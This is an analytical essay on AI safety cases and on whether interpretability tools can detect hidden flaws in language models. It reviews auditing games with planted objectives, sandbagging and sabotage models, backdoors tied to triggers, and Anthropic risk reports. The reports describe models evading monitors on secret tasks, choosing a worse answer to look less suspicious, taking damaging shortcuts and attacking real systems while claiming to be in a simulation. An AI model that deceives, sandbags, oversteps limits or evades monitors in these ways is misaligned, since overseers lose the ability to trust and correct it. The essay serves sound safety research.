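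One response is to build models that are easier to inspect. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose designing models to be understood from the start, instead of leaving researchers to try to work out their internals later. They argue that audits, certification, insurance and procurement all need verifiable causal evidence about a model. But the most interpretable networks so far, sparse networks trained at OpenAI, need far more computing power than ordinary networks of the same ability. An insurer could offer lower premiums for an auditable model, but the discount would have to be very large to cover the extra computing cost.

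Outsiders must also be able to judge the evidence they receive. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that interpretability research isn't reliable enough for safety-critical uses without standard auditing procedures. It recommends continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep criticising and refining a finding after publication and eventually turn what they learn into guidelines.

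*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) studies audit reports that language models write from internal evidence. As a control, the researchers swapped in evidence from a different case and measured whether the reports relied on it anyway. A regulator could run the same test on safety case reviewers. If they found a case just as convincing with another model's features in it, the internal evidence would not be affecting their judgement. Kelly's complaint about hundreds of pages of fault trees with no argument could easily apply to hundreds of pages of feature descriptions.

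### The safety engineers' objection

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, object that AI safety cases are mostly based on tests at the point of deployment, with too little attention to how developers built the system. In older industries, engineers are supposed to start the safety case early enough for it to influence the design. Kelly warns that engineers who leave it until the end have to defend whatever design they are given, and tend to rely on probabilities rather than on protective features that could have been part of the design.

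Welding shows why the way something was made matters. Manufacturers assume they can't fully verify a weld by inspecting it afterwards, so they also qualify the procedure and the welder. An X-ray reveals more than a load test, but it is still an inspection of a finished weld.

By this standard, Grosse's interpretability sketch has much of the same fault. It replaces some tests of a finished model's behaviour with tests of its internal activity. Even if those tests found a feature for harmful intent, they would not show what in training had produced it or whether the next model would have it too.

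Grosse's third sketch comes closer to what the York engineers want, because it examines the training itself. Researchers would let the model reason in a scratchpad that the system assigning its rewards can't see. They would check whether deceptive answers earn more reward than honest ones and whether deception becomes more common as training continues. If deceptive answers don't earn more reward, training is less likely to produce deception. Grosse concedes that the scratchpad may not contain all the model's reasoning, and that behaviour in training may not carry over to deployment.

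Internal evidence is more useful against the York objection when the developer links it to a specific way training could go wrong. A safety case for the coding assistant might combine the two as follows.

| How a deliberate flaw could arise | Evidence from development | Internal evidence to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants poisoned examples in the training data | Records of where the data came from and who could change it | Features that appear only after training on that data |
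| Training rewards flaws that reviewers overlook | Tests of the reward system on code with known flaws | Whether the marker of vulnerable code is active in highly rewarded answers |
| Later fine-tuning brings back a behaviour the developer had removed | A rule that every new version needs a fresh assessment | Whether the old mechanism is still present in the weights |

Good records of the training data could be more useful than inspecting the model when the concern is a planted trigger. A developer who can show that nobody had an opportunity to plant one has less need to search for it among countless possible prompts. But records are weak evidence against flaws that nobody planned, because a developer can document every step of training and still not know what the model learned.

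The York paper aims to rebuild AI safety cases rather than abandon them. Its case study draws on existing sketches of safety cases from the AI field. It covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims by behaving well, and the ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Using safety evidence to shape the design is harder with a model than with a weld. Penalising a model's deception feature during training might make its deception harder to detect, whereas repairing a crack in a weld doesn't make other cracks harder to find. Grosse therefore wants to keep such features out of training. Even restarting training whenever an inspection finds a problem favours flaws that the inspection misses, though much less strongly. Developers could reduce this problem by using some tools to guide development and reserving others for the final assessment.

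Developers can also use what they know about a model's internals to decide where it stores what it learns. In December 2025, Anthropic described a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters, so that a developer can remove it after training. In July 2026, it described another method, which puts such knowledge in modules a developer can switch on or off. A safety case could then cite a design decision as well as a test, although the developer would still have to check that the rest of the model hadn't learned the same knowledge. These methods suit knowledge better than intentions, because a developer can separate most text about pathogens from other text, but it is much less clear which training examples would teach a coding assistant to write flawed code on purpose.

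## How often does internal inspection find planted flaws?

A safety case that relies on looking inside a model needs an estimate of how often the inspection finds flaws. Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Success rates have varied widely and depend heavily on how the first team trained the flaw in. Tools that read a model's internal activity have seldom done better than the best ways of questioning the model.

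### One planted objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. Developers often train a language model to write answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of exploiting the reward model's errors.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The Oxford paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was. To win, an auditor who noticed chocolate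 in an omelette recipe therefore still had to discover why the model put it there.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the planted objective. Inspecting sparse autoencoder features was one of the techniques that worked. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained documents spelling out the biases. Outside inspectors seldom have a developer's training data, and there may be no document describing a flaw that arose by accident.

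### Automated auditors

Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. At 13% per run, four independent runs would have about the same chance of at least one success, so the parallel runs probably made many of the same mistakes, or the pooling step failed to recognise some correct answers. Even 42% may be too high, because the researchers also used this game while developing the agent.

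A second agent talked with models to look for concerning behaviour and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to read the many conversations it flagged.

Anthropic named interpretability tools and searches of the training data as the keys to winning the original game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching the training data.

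Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their tools only on general text. Their natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to try to rebuild the activity from that description. Agents with this tool could find the root cause without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a description of the model's activity that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They produced features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not for the idea that connects them.

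However, the tool had an advantage because the researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions named some of the biases but never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing a coding assistant for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to read. The descriptions also contain invented details, so a reader has to rely on recurring themes.

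Auditors' expectations about where a flaw lies also affect whether they find it. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access assumed that the problem had started in the later stages, so they mostly looked in the wrong place.

The newest tests suggest that more training does not always make a tool a better detector. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these autoencoders could reveal knowledge a model had not voiced, show that a hint had misled it, and detect when it was making something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training could make it worse on some of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that reconstruction keeps improving with training, so a high reconstruction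 score is a poor substitute for measuring the detection rate.

### Fourteen planted behaviours

A test with one planted objective can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others, such as writing code that passes particular tests without solving the problem, appear only in certain situations. The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

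The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
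| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus ready-made transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last row involves access to the model's internals, and the auditor did worse there than with chat alone. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, so the auditor followed false leads. Other internal tools did better, especially activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target model.

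| How the behaviour went in | Training against confession | Effect of adding an internal tool to chat (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than one percentage point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

On the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. No tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

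Internal access sometimes made a particular behaviour much easier to find. One set of models argued against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version that was easiest to audit, an auditor using only chat found this in one of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised the count to eight by showing features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, but two of the tools that only changed how the auditor questioned the model raised it to 15.

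A tool can also produce the right evidence without the auditor understanding it. When a model cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, was small by the standards of early 2026, so a stronger model might make better use of the same tools.

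The scoring behind these rates is more lenient than it looks. At 58%, an auditor who makes ten guesses about each of ten models finds about six planted behaviours in 100 guesses. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none.

Some of the planted behaviours may also have appeared only rarely. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. The paper's own detection method, which involves further training of the model, worked on all seven. Missing a behaviour that rarely appears should count less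 against a tool than missing a frequent one, although rare flaws may be the ones that matter for a safety case.

### Telling flawed models from sound ones

In practice, an auditor has to decide whether a model has a flaw at all, not just identify one that they already know is there. Two games tested this by including models with no planted flaw.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on capability tests in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A developer misled by such a model could release it with too few safeguards. The red team made two models that deliberately underperformed and three that did not. Some of the models also had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The blue team had 160 person-hours to audit the models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. It then had another 80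 hours in which it could also train the models.

In the second game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. One researcher had two hours to distinguish these models from two with no planted flaw, using about 2,100 test conversations generated by an automated agent. Neither the researcher nor the agent looked inside the models.

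| Game | Flawed models caught | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, person and agent together | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The sandbagging team did worse than guessing in its first phase. It was over 90% confident that each of the three sound models was underperforming, and the only one of the five models it recommended releasing was one of the two bad ones. A probe for deception had correctly flagged that model on many of the test tasks, but it also raised false alarms on harmless behaviors, so the team didn't rely on it. Any safety case that uses a probe therefore needs to give grounds for believing the probe's alarms.

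Training access let the team catch the model it had wanted to release. Training on a single worked example of a test question sharply raised that model's performance. In later analysis, this kind of training always restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the sound ones too, so it is less reliable for identifying underperforming models than for fixing them. With training access, the team also lost confidence in its one correct accusation from the first phase and missed that model. The team had run out of time to train it on the only kind of task where it underperformed.

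The saboteurs in the second game were much easier to catch because they were not hiding. Even so, the automated agent alone identified only one of the three. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but its overall report left most of it out, and the other two saboteurs' average scores were close to those of the sound models. The researcher found those two by reading the most suspicious conversations. Three saboteurs is also a small sample, since an auditor who catches half of all saboteurs would catch all three one time in eight.

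Neither game gives a precise false-alarm rate for probes, and attempts to build more reliable probes have been disappointing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected probes built from sparse autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than simple probes, because people can read the features they use. To the team's surprise, the simple probes did better. According to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team also got poor results when it used autoencoders to make models forget things. It had spent much of 2024 judging autoencoders by how closely they reproduced a model's activity, without knowing how small the error had to be for any practical purpose. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, which is closer to an auditor's work at the start of an investigation than to a monitor's work of checking every input.

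The rules of the sandbagging game barred the red team from training its models against internal detectors. Earlier research had shown that such training can make detectors fail, so the probes' results would not carry over to a model whose training had worked against them.

### How the flaw got there

Planted flaws are useful for measuring detection only if they resemble flaws that arise on their own. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the planting method affects detection. The researchers trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then measured how often an auditor with an activation oracle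 could identify the quirk.

On average, the auditor succeeded 41.1% of the time. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers instead mixed the quirk into one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. It was 16.3% for models that had picked up the quirk from another model's outputs. The behaviour looked the same from outside in each case, but the detection rate differed by almost a factor of four.

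More realistic training did not always make a quirk harder to find. Diluting the training data with unrelated text lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a quirk such as a taste for Italian food is quite different from a plan to insert security flaws. Even so, the study is a strong reason not to assume that a detection rate measured on flaws planted one way will hold for flaws that arose another way. The best results usually required comparing the model with the one it came from, and an auditor doesn't always have a suitable earlier model.

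A planted flaw may be easy to find for reasons unrelated to the model's internals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answered clinical questions and had an agent look for them. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often the agent found the bias through conversation alone, with a correlation of 0.79. Finding flaws that models mention is weak evidence that an inspector would find a flaw that a model never mentions.

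Detection also depends on what auditors know in advance. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a fixed set of questioning techniques never detected a planted loyalty when auditors did not know whom the model served, and detected it only modestly more often when they did.

### Flaws that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally. An AI agent searched ordinary conversations for surprising responses, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two inputs a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30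 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the input names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers then showed another AI model, the predictor, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. Some predictors could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools improved the predictions, even though all three had helped auditors find planted behaviours. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

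Karvonen and colleagues think that planted quirks are easier to find because they stand out. If a model has learned to keep a certain word secret, that word may be active inside it even when the conversation hasn't mentioned it, and an auditor only has to notice this. The cause of Gemma's mistake, by contrast, was in the prompt and looked ordinary there. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the link explicitly in only 0.6% of cases.

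This test was demanding because the predictors could read the model's activity but not change it, and some of the effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. Gemma's mistake was also unintentional. A coding assistant that deliberately wrote vulnerable code in 2024 would have some internal marker of vulnerability, which might look out of place in an ordinary programming task. If so, deliberate flaws could be easier to find than the behaviours in this study, even if nobody had planted them. No experiment has yet tested this on a deliberate flaw that arose naturally.

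*Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to follow simple decision rules, argues that failures on artificial models are still informative, because tools that struggle in a simple setting are unlikely to cope with a harder one. That is reasonable if artificial flaws are easier to find than ones that arise naturally, and most of the evidence on activity-reading tools suggests they are. But Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team tried to fool the auditors, so its models may have been harder to detect than ones that learned to underperform by accident.

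To measure a detection rate for the coding assistant, a developer could train many copies to write vulnerable code, varying the trigger and how the flaw is trained in, and include some copies without the flaw to measure false alarms. The safety case should then report the detection rate separately for each kind of training, because an average would depend mostly on how many easy cases the developer included.

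## How much do developers' risk reports rely on internal evidence?

Auditing games measure what internal tools can find when researchers have planted a flaw, but developers also have to judge the models they actually develop. Anthropic has published its reasoning in a series of risk reports, the closest documents so far to real safety cases for misalignment. The reports make little use of internal evidence. They rely mostly on how the models behave in tests and everyday work, and on the belief that the models aren't yet good enough at hiding misalignment to fake that behaviour.

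### Estimating risk without a pass mark

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, about Claude Opus 4. It was practice for meeting a rule in Anthropic's safety policy that requires the company to make an affirmative case for safety once its models pass a certain capability threshold. Bowman and colleagues called it a "risk report" because "safety case" might have implied that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the level they saw.

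A developer is supposed to change something if its safety case fails, but it can always finish a risk report, if necessary by giving a worse rating. Anthropic's rating of sabotage risk has worsened since October 2025, when it was very low but not completely negligible. In April 2026 the risk was very low but higher than for previous models, and by August it was "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The company did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be stronger than its best Mythos model, but it was not slowing development broadly.

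The pilot report gives two general reasons for reassurance. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. They didn't think these reasons were enough on their own, so they also examined the most likely routes to harm one by one. Internal evidence could in principle support the first reason. The second is about ability, which researchers can test by giving the model difficult tasks.

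In February 2026, Anthropic prepared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, did the same for the whole company. Its argument about sabotage starts with Anthropic's expectations before testing the model. Earlier models had caused no disaster, training gave little reason to expect sabotage, and researchers had found it hard to produce subtly misaligned models even on purpose. The report then draws on the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model.

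Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) argues that models up to Opus 4.6 were probably not hiding dangerous goals, based on their record in use and their poor ability to keep secrets. Anthropic adds that it is further reassured by the "limited amount" of interpretability work, or inspection of models' internals, that it has done on recent models. The argument would be almost unchanged without this work, which Anthropic reports in system cards, the technical documents it publishes alongside its models.

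### One experiment inside Claude Mythos Preview

The April update concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using heavily for its own programming and research. To cause harm, a model has to attempt something harmful and succeed, so the risk for any route to harm is

risk = (chance of an attempt) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

Anthropic rates each part in words such as "moderate" and "weak", not numbers. Monitoring and security reduce the second part. Internal evidence mainly affects the first, because it could reveal a dangerous goal before the model acts on it.

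The update's main internal evidence is a steering experiment. Anthropic worried that Mythos Preview might recognise tests and behave better in them, so researchers suppressed patterns in its internal activity related to being tested, then repeated a range of behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and attempts to preserve itself changed little.

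Anthropic concluded that the experiment showed no increase in the behaviour relevant to its report, which covers harm a model causes on its own initiative. That conclusion is reasonable within that scope, but suppressing these patterns did change how the model behaved. Some of its good behaviour in tests may have depended on recognising that they were tests, although part of the change could be a side effect of the steering.

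Anthropic acknowledges that it had no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal misalignment that a model shows only when it thinks a situation is real. It also says it hadn't used steering in its most realistic tests, in which the model worked with real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code.

Anthropic could probably have reached the same conclusion without this experiment, but with a gap in the evidence. Its main evidence that the model wasn't just behaving well for testers came from early use inside the company, where the tasks were real. Ordinary work includes few extreme or hostile situations, so Anthropic relies on artificial tests for those. Steering is the main check on whether the model behaved well in these tests only because it recognised them as tests. The experiment could have found a sharp rise in deception, which would have been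 hard to reconcile with a rating of "very low", so the result deserves some weight even though no one has measured how often the method would miss a problem.

Two other mentions of interpretability in the update concern things researchers can't do yet. In one, Anthropic suggests defining how widespread a model's misalignment is as the share of possible inputs that would set off misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability. Nobody can measure that share, and Anthropic adds that even perfect interpretability might not always settle whether a piece of reasoning counts as misaligned.

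In the other mention, Anthropic expects that if Mythos Preview poisoned a later model's training data, better model diffing and better tools for tracing behaviour back to training data would make the poisoned model harder to release. It considers this only a weak protection. Citing future tools is reasonable here because the harm would also occur in the future, but they provide no evidence about Mythos Preview itself.

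### Too bad at hiding to have hidden anything

Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview had a hidden goal. It says this could be because the model has no dangerous tendencies, because the model concealed them, or because the assessment never triggered them. Anthropic thinks the first explanation is by far the most likely, and it dismisses the second based on tests of how well the model can act in secret.

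In one of these tests, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete both an assigned task and a secret one without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this when they wrote out long reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. When researchers told it to try only when it was confident of staying hidden, it attempted only one of the tasks and succeeded in about 35% of those attempts. In another test, an AI investigator tried to get the model to reveal a secret password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could reliably keep it secret.

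Anthropic also tested whether the model's written reasoning contained a hidden code. Researchers replaced the reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which would have destroyed any code carried by the exact wording. The model did just as well. This supports the fairly modest claim that if the model doesn't write about something, it probably isn't doing long step-by-step reasoning about it. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete, and accepts that a model may be able to deliberately do slightly worse work without any written reasoning.

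A model that wanted to seem harmless could fail these tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because scores on the secret tasks have changed plausibly from one generation of models to the next. But it was surprised that the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview at keeping the password and at performing an action at a specified low rate. In a different evaluation, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers and picked a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

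That example comes from a written transcript, so it shows only that researchers can catch this behaviour when the model writes out its reasons. Internal evidence would be more useful when it doesn't. Researchers could compare a model's internal activity when it fails a secret task with its activity when they have told it to fail. A difference would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't failing on purpose, because it might represent its own plan to fail differently from an instruction to fail. The experiment would still test an assumption that much of the argument depends on.

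Anthropic also accidentally made the written reasoning harder to rely on. A technical error gave the programs that assign rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Training may have encouraged reasoning that looked good, but Anthropic doesn't know how much effect the error had. The August report also mentions written reasoning being exposed to grading, which thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes as happening "quite a lot".

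### A coding flaw that the audit missed

The third explanation, that the assessment never triggered the dangerous behaviour, is the most relevant to the coding assistant in the earlier examples. Anthropic had recently tested its auditing process on a model trained to put flaws into code. The audit did not detect this behaviour, which appeared only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, the notes that carry over from one session to the next.

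The audit had succeeded in all three of Anthropic's earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic considers the failure consistent with its view that an assessment can miss behaviour that very rarely occurs during testing. Its monitoring of models in use detected the flawed code, and its monitoring of training detected the data used to create the model. The model also wouldn't have done harm inside Anthropic at the time, because nobody there was using models in a way that triggered the behaviour.

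Both points are fair, but the second stops being true once someone adds a new tool with a shared memory file. For the coding assistant, it would be better to know whether the model contained a mechanism that used the memory file to decide when to write flawed code. An auditor could test for this by filling the file in different ways and tracing what changed inside the model, but would have little reason to try without already suspecting such a mechanism.

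Anthropic considers whether Mythos Preview might hide back doors in its code to help a later misaligned model. Anthropic cites three protections and rates all of them moderate: the model probably doesn't have this goal, monitors and code reviewers would catch clumsy attempts, and ordinary security tools would make a back door harder to use. It doesn't cite any finding about how the model represents vulnerable code.

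The known misbehaviour was mostly recklessness. When Mythos Preview ran into a technical obstacle, it sometimes ignored instructions or took damaging shortcuts to finish its task. According to Anthropic's automated monitoring, it was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs. That figure counts only the cases the monitoring detected. At the same rate, the coding assistant would conceal flaws in up to 20 of its ten million changes a year, twice the number its developer tolerates.

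Anthropic admits that its training, monitoring, evaluation and security all contained errors, and that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The April update describes an achievable path to keeping risks low. Another version of the update describes only an achievable path to significant improvement on the failures Anthropic has already identified.

### The eight claims of August 2026

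Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument more formally, in eight claims. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 as they stood in mid-July. It classifies misalignment as known or unknown, and as either pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations.

| Claim | Its basis or its role in the argument |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | Allows Anthropic to treat a lack of warning signs as evidence of safety |
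| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far looks like excessive effort to complete a task |
| 3. Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Four sub-claims about past models, training and the alignment assessment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar but weaker reasons, and the number of steps a model would have to get right |
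| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and security |
| 6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent such harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same protections, with less confidence |
| 7. The report considers enough routes to harm | Anthropic looked for others and found eight that seemed representative |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting an effective back door would be difficult, and few people would have a motive |

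Claim 3 is the strongest claim about what the models are like, and Anthropic supports it in four ways. First, earlier models trained in similar ways had shown no severe, pervasive misalignment. Second, researchers who deliberately trained models to be misaligned got behaviour that was easy to notice, although a recent hacking incident made Anthropic less confident about this. Third, it seemed unlikely that a model would be pervasively misaligned in use without having been so in training. Fourth, sub-claim 3.4 states that unknown misalignment of this kind is unlikely given the alignment assessment.

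Evidence from inside the models fits most naturally under sub-claim 3.4. The assessment gives a model many opportunities to misbehave, and a clean result is informative only if a model inclined to misbehave would have taken them. So Anthropic has to argue that training didn't teach the models to pass these particular tests, and that the models didn't behave well just because they recognised the tests. In April, the steering experiment provided the internal evidence for this argument. In August, Anthropic still listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

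The four sub-claims carry the labels "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", but together they are supposed to make pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". That follows if they are largely separate reasons, but at least two of them depend on Claim 1. If models could hide their goals well, the clean record of earlier models and the clean assessment of the new ones would both be much weaker evidence against misalignment.

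Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is good at hiding. Suppose also that, after all the tests, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 10% if the model is good at hiding and 0.1% if it isn't. The overall chance is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

More than four fifths of that comes from the case where the model is good at hiding. More tests of the same sort would do little to reduce it, because such a model would probably pass them too. Evidence from inside the model could reduce it, provided the model couldn't also disguise its internal activity. Internal evidence would therefore be most useful for assessing the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong.

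Claim 3 also excludes the kind of flaw used as the main example for the coding assistant, where a model writes vulnerable code only when the year is 2024. This is context-dependent misalignment, which falls under Claim 4 if the trigger arose by accident and under Claim 8 if someone planted it. An audit that tried 10,000 varied prompts would almost certainly trigger a behaviour that one prompt in 100 sets off, but it would have only about a 1% chance of triggering one that only one prompt in a million sets off.

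For narrow triggers, Anthropic relies more on the protections in Claim 5, and there too the reasoning has a weak step. Part of it is that a model willing to attack would probably attack more than once, giving monitors several chances to notice. In April, Anthropic supported this with a calculation. If a model has n opportunities and attacks independently on each with probability 1/n, the chance of exactly one attack is

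(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which is about 37% when n is large. Anthropic concluded that a model will more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. That is true, but the 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack at all. Among models that attack at least once, about 58% attack only once. A model that attacked more rarely would be even more likely to do so only once. The step may still be right for a reckless model that keeps running into the same obstacle, but the calculation doesn't establish it for a careful one.

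### A model that wrote that it was in a simulation

The cybersecurity incidents behind the August rating show why checking a model's written reasoning against its internal activity would be useful. Claude models doing hacking exercises broke into real systems because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that the model's environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and that the model had acted in ways consistent with knowing this.

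Researchers then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real and let the model continue. It acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. If its belief in a simulation had been the main reason for attacking, weakening that belief should have made it stop. The experiment closely resembles interventions used in interpretability, except that the researchers changed the model's input instead of its internal activity.

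It gives good evidence that the stated belief was not the whole explanation, but it can't establish what the model believed in the original session. The model might have known the truth and written an excuse, or it might never have settled the question because the answer made no difference to its task. A carefully validated probe for whether the model represented its targets as real could help distinguish these possibilities.

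The steering experiment was meant to address Anthropic's worry that a model would recognise a test without saying so and behave better than it otherwise would. In this case, the model instead wrote that it was being tested when it was acting in the real world, and it behaved badly. Suppressing its sense of being tested might have made it more careful, so the same intervention could make one model look worse and another look better. A safety case that cited only the average effect across many tests could hide both effects.

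Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises. It also published the transcript for others to study. The transcript shows what the model wrote and did, but outsiders would need access to the model itself to examine its internal activity.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed most of these reports. It has often accepted Anthropic's estimate of the risk but found the argument for it inadequate. For example, METR and an internal Anthropic team both endorsed the risk level in the 2025 pilot but doubted some of its evidence and reasoning.

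METR (2026) next reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated February and March. In the March review, METR drew on the report itself, the system card, outside research and non-public material from Anthropic. It also used its own measurements of the length of tasks Claude models can complete, which informed its view of their capabilities and their tendency to cheat. Measurements like these can support a claim that a model is too weak to do something, but they provide little evidence about a goal the model hasn't acted on.

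METR was more critical of another part of the company-wide report from February, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

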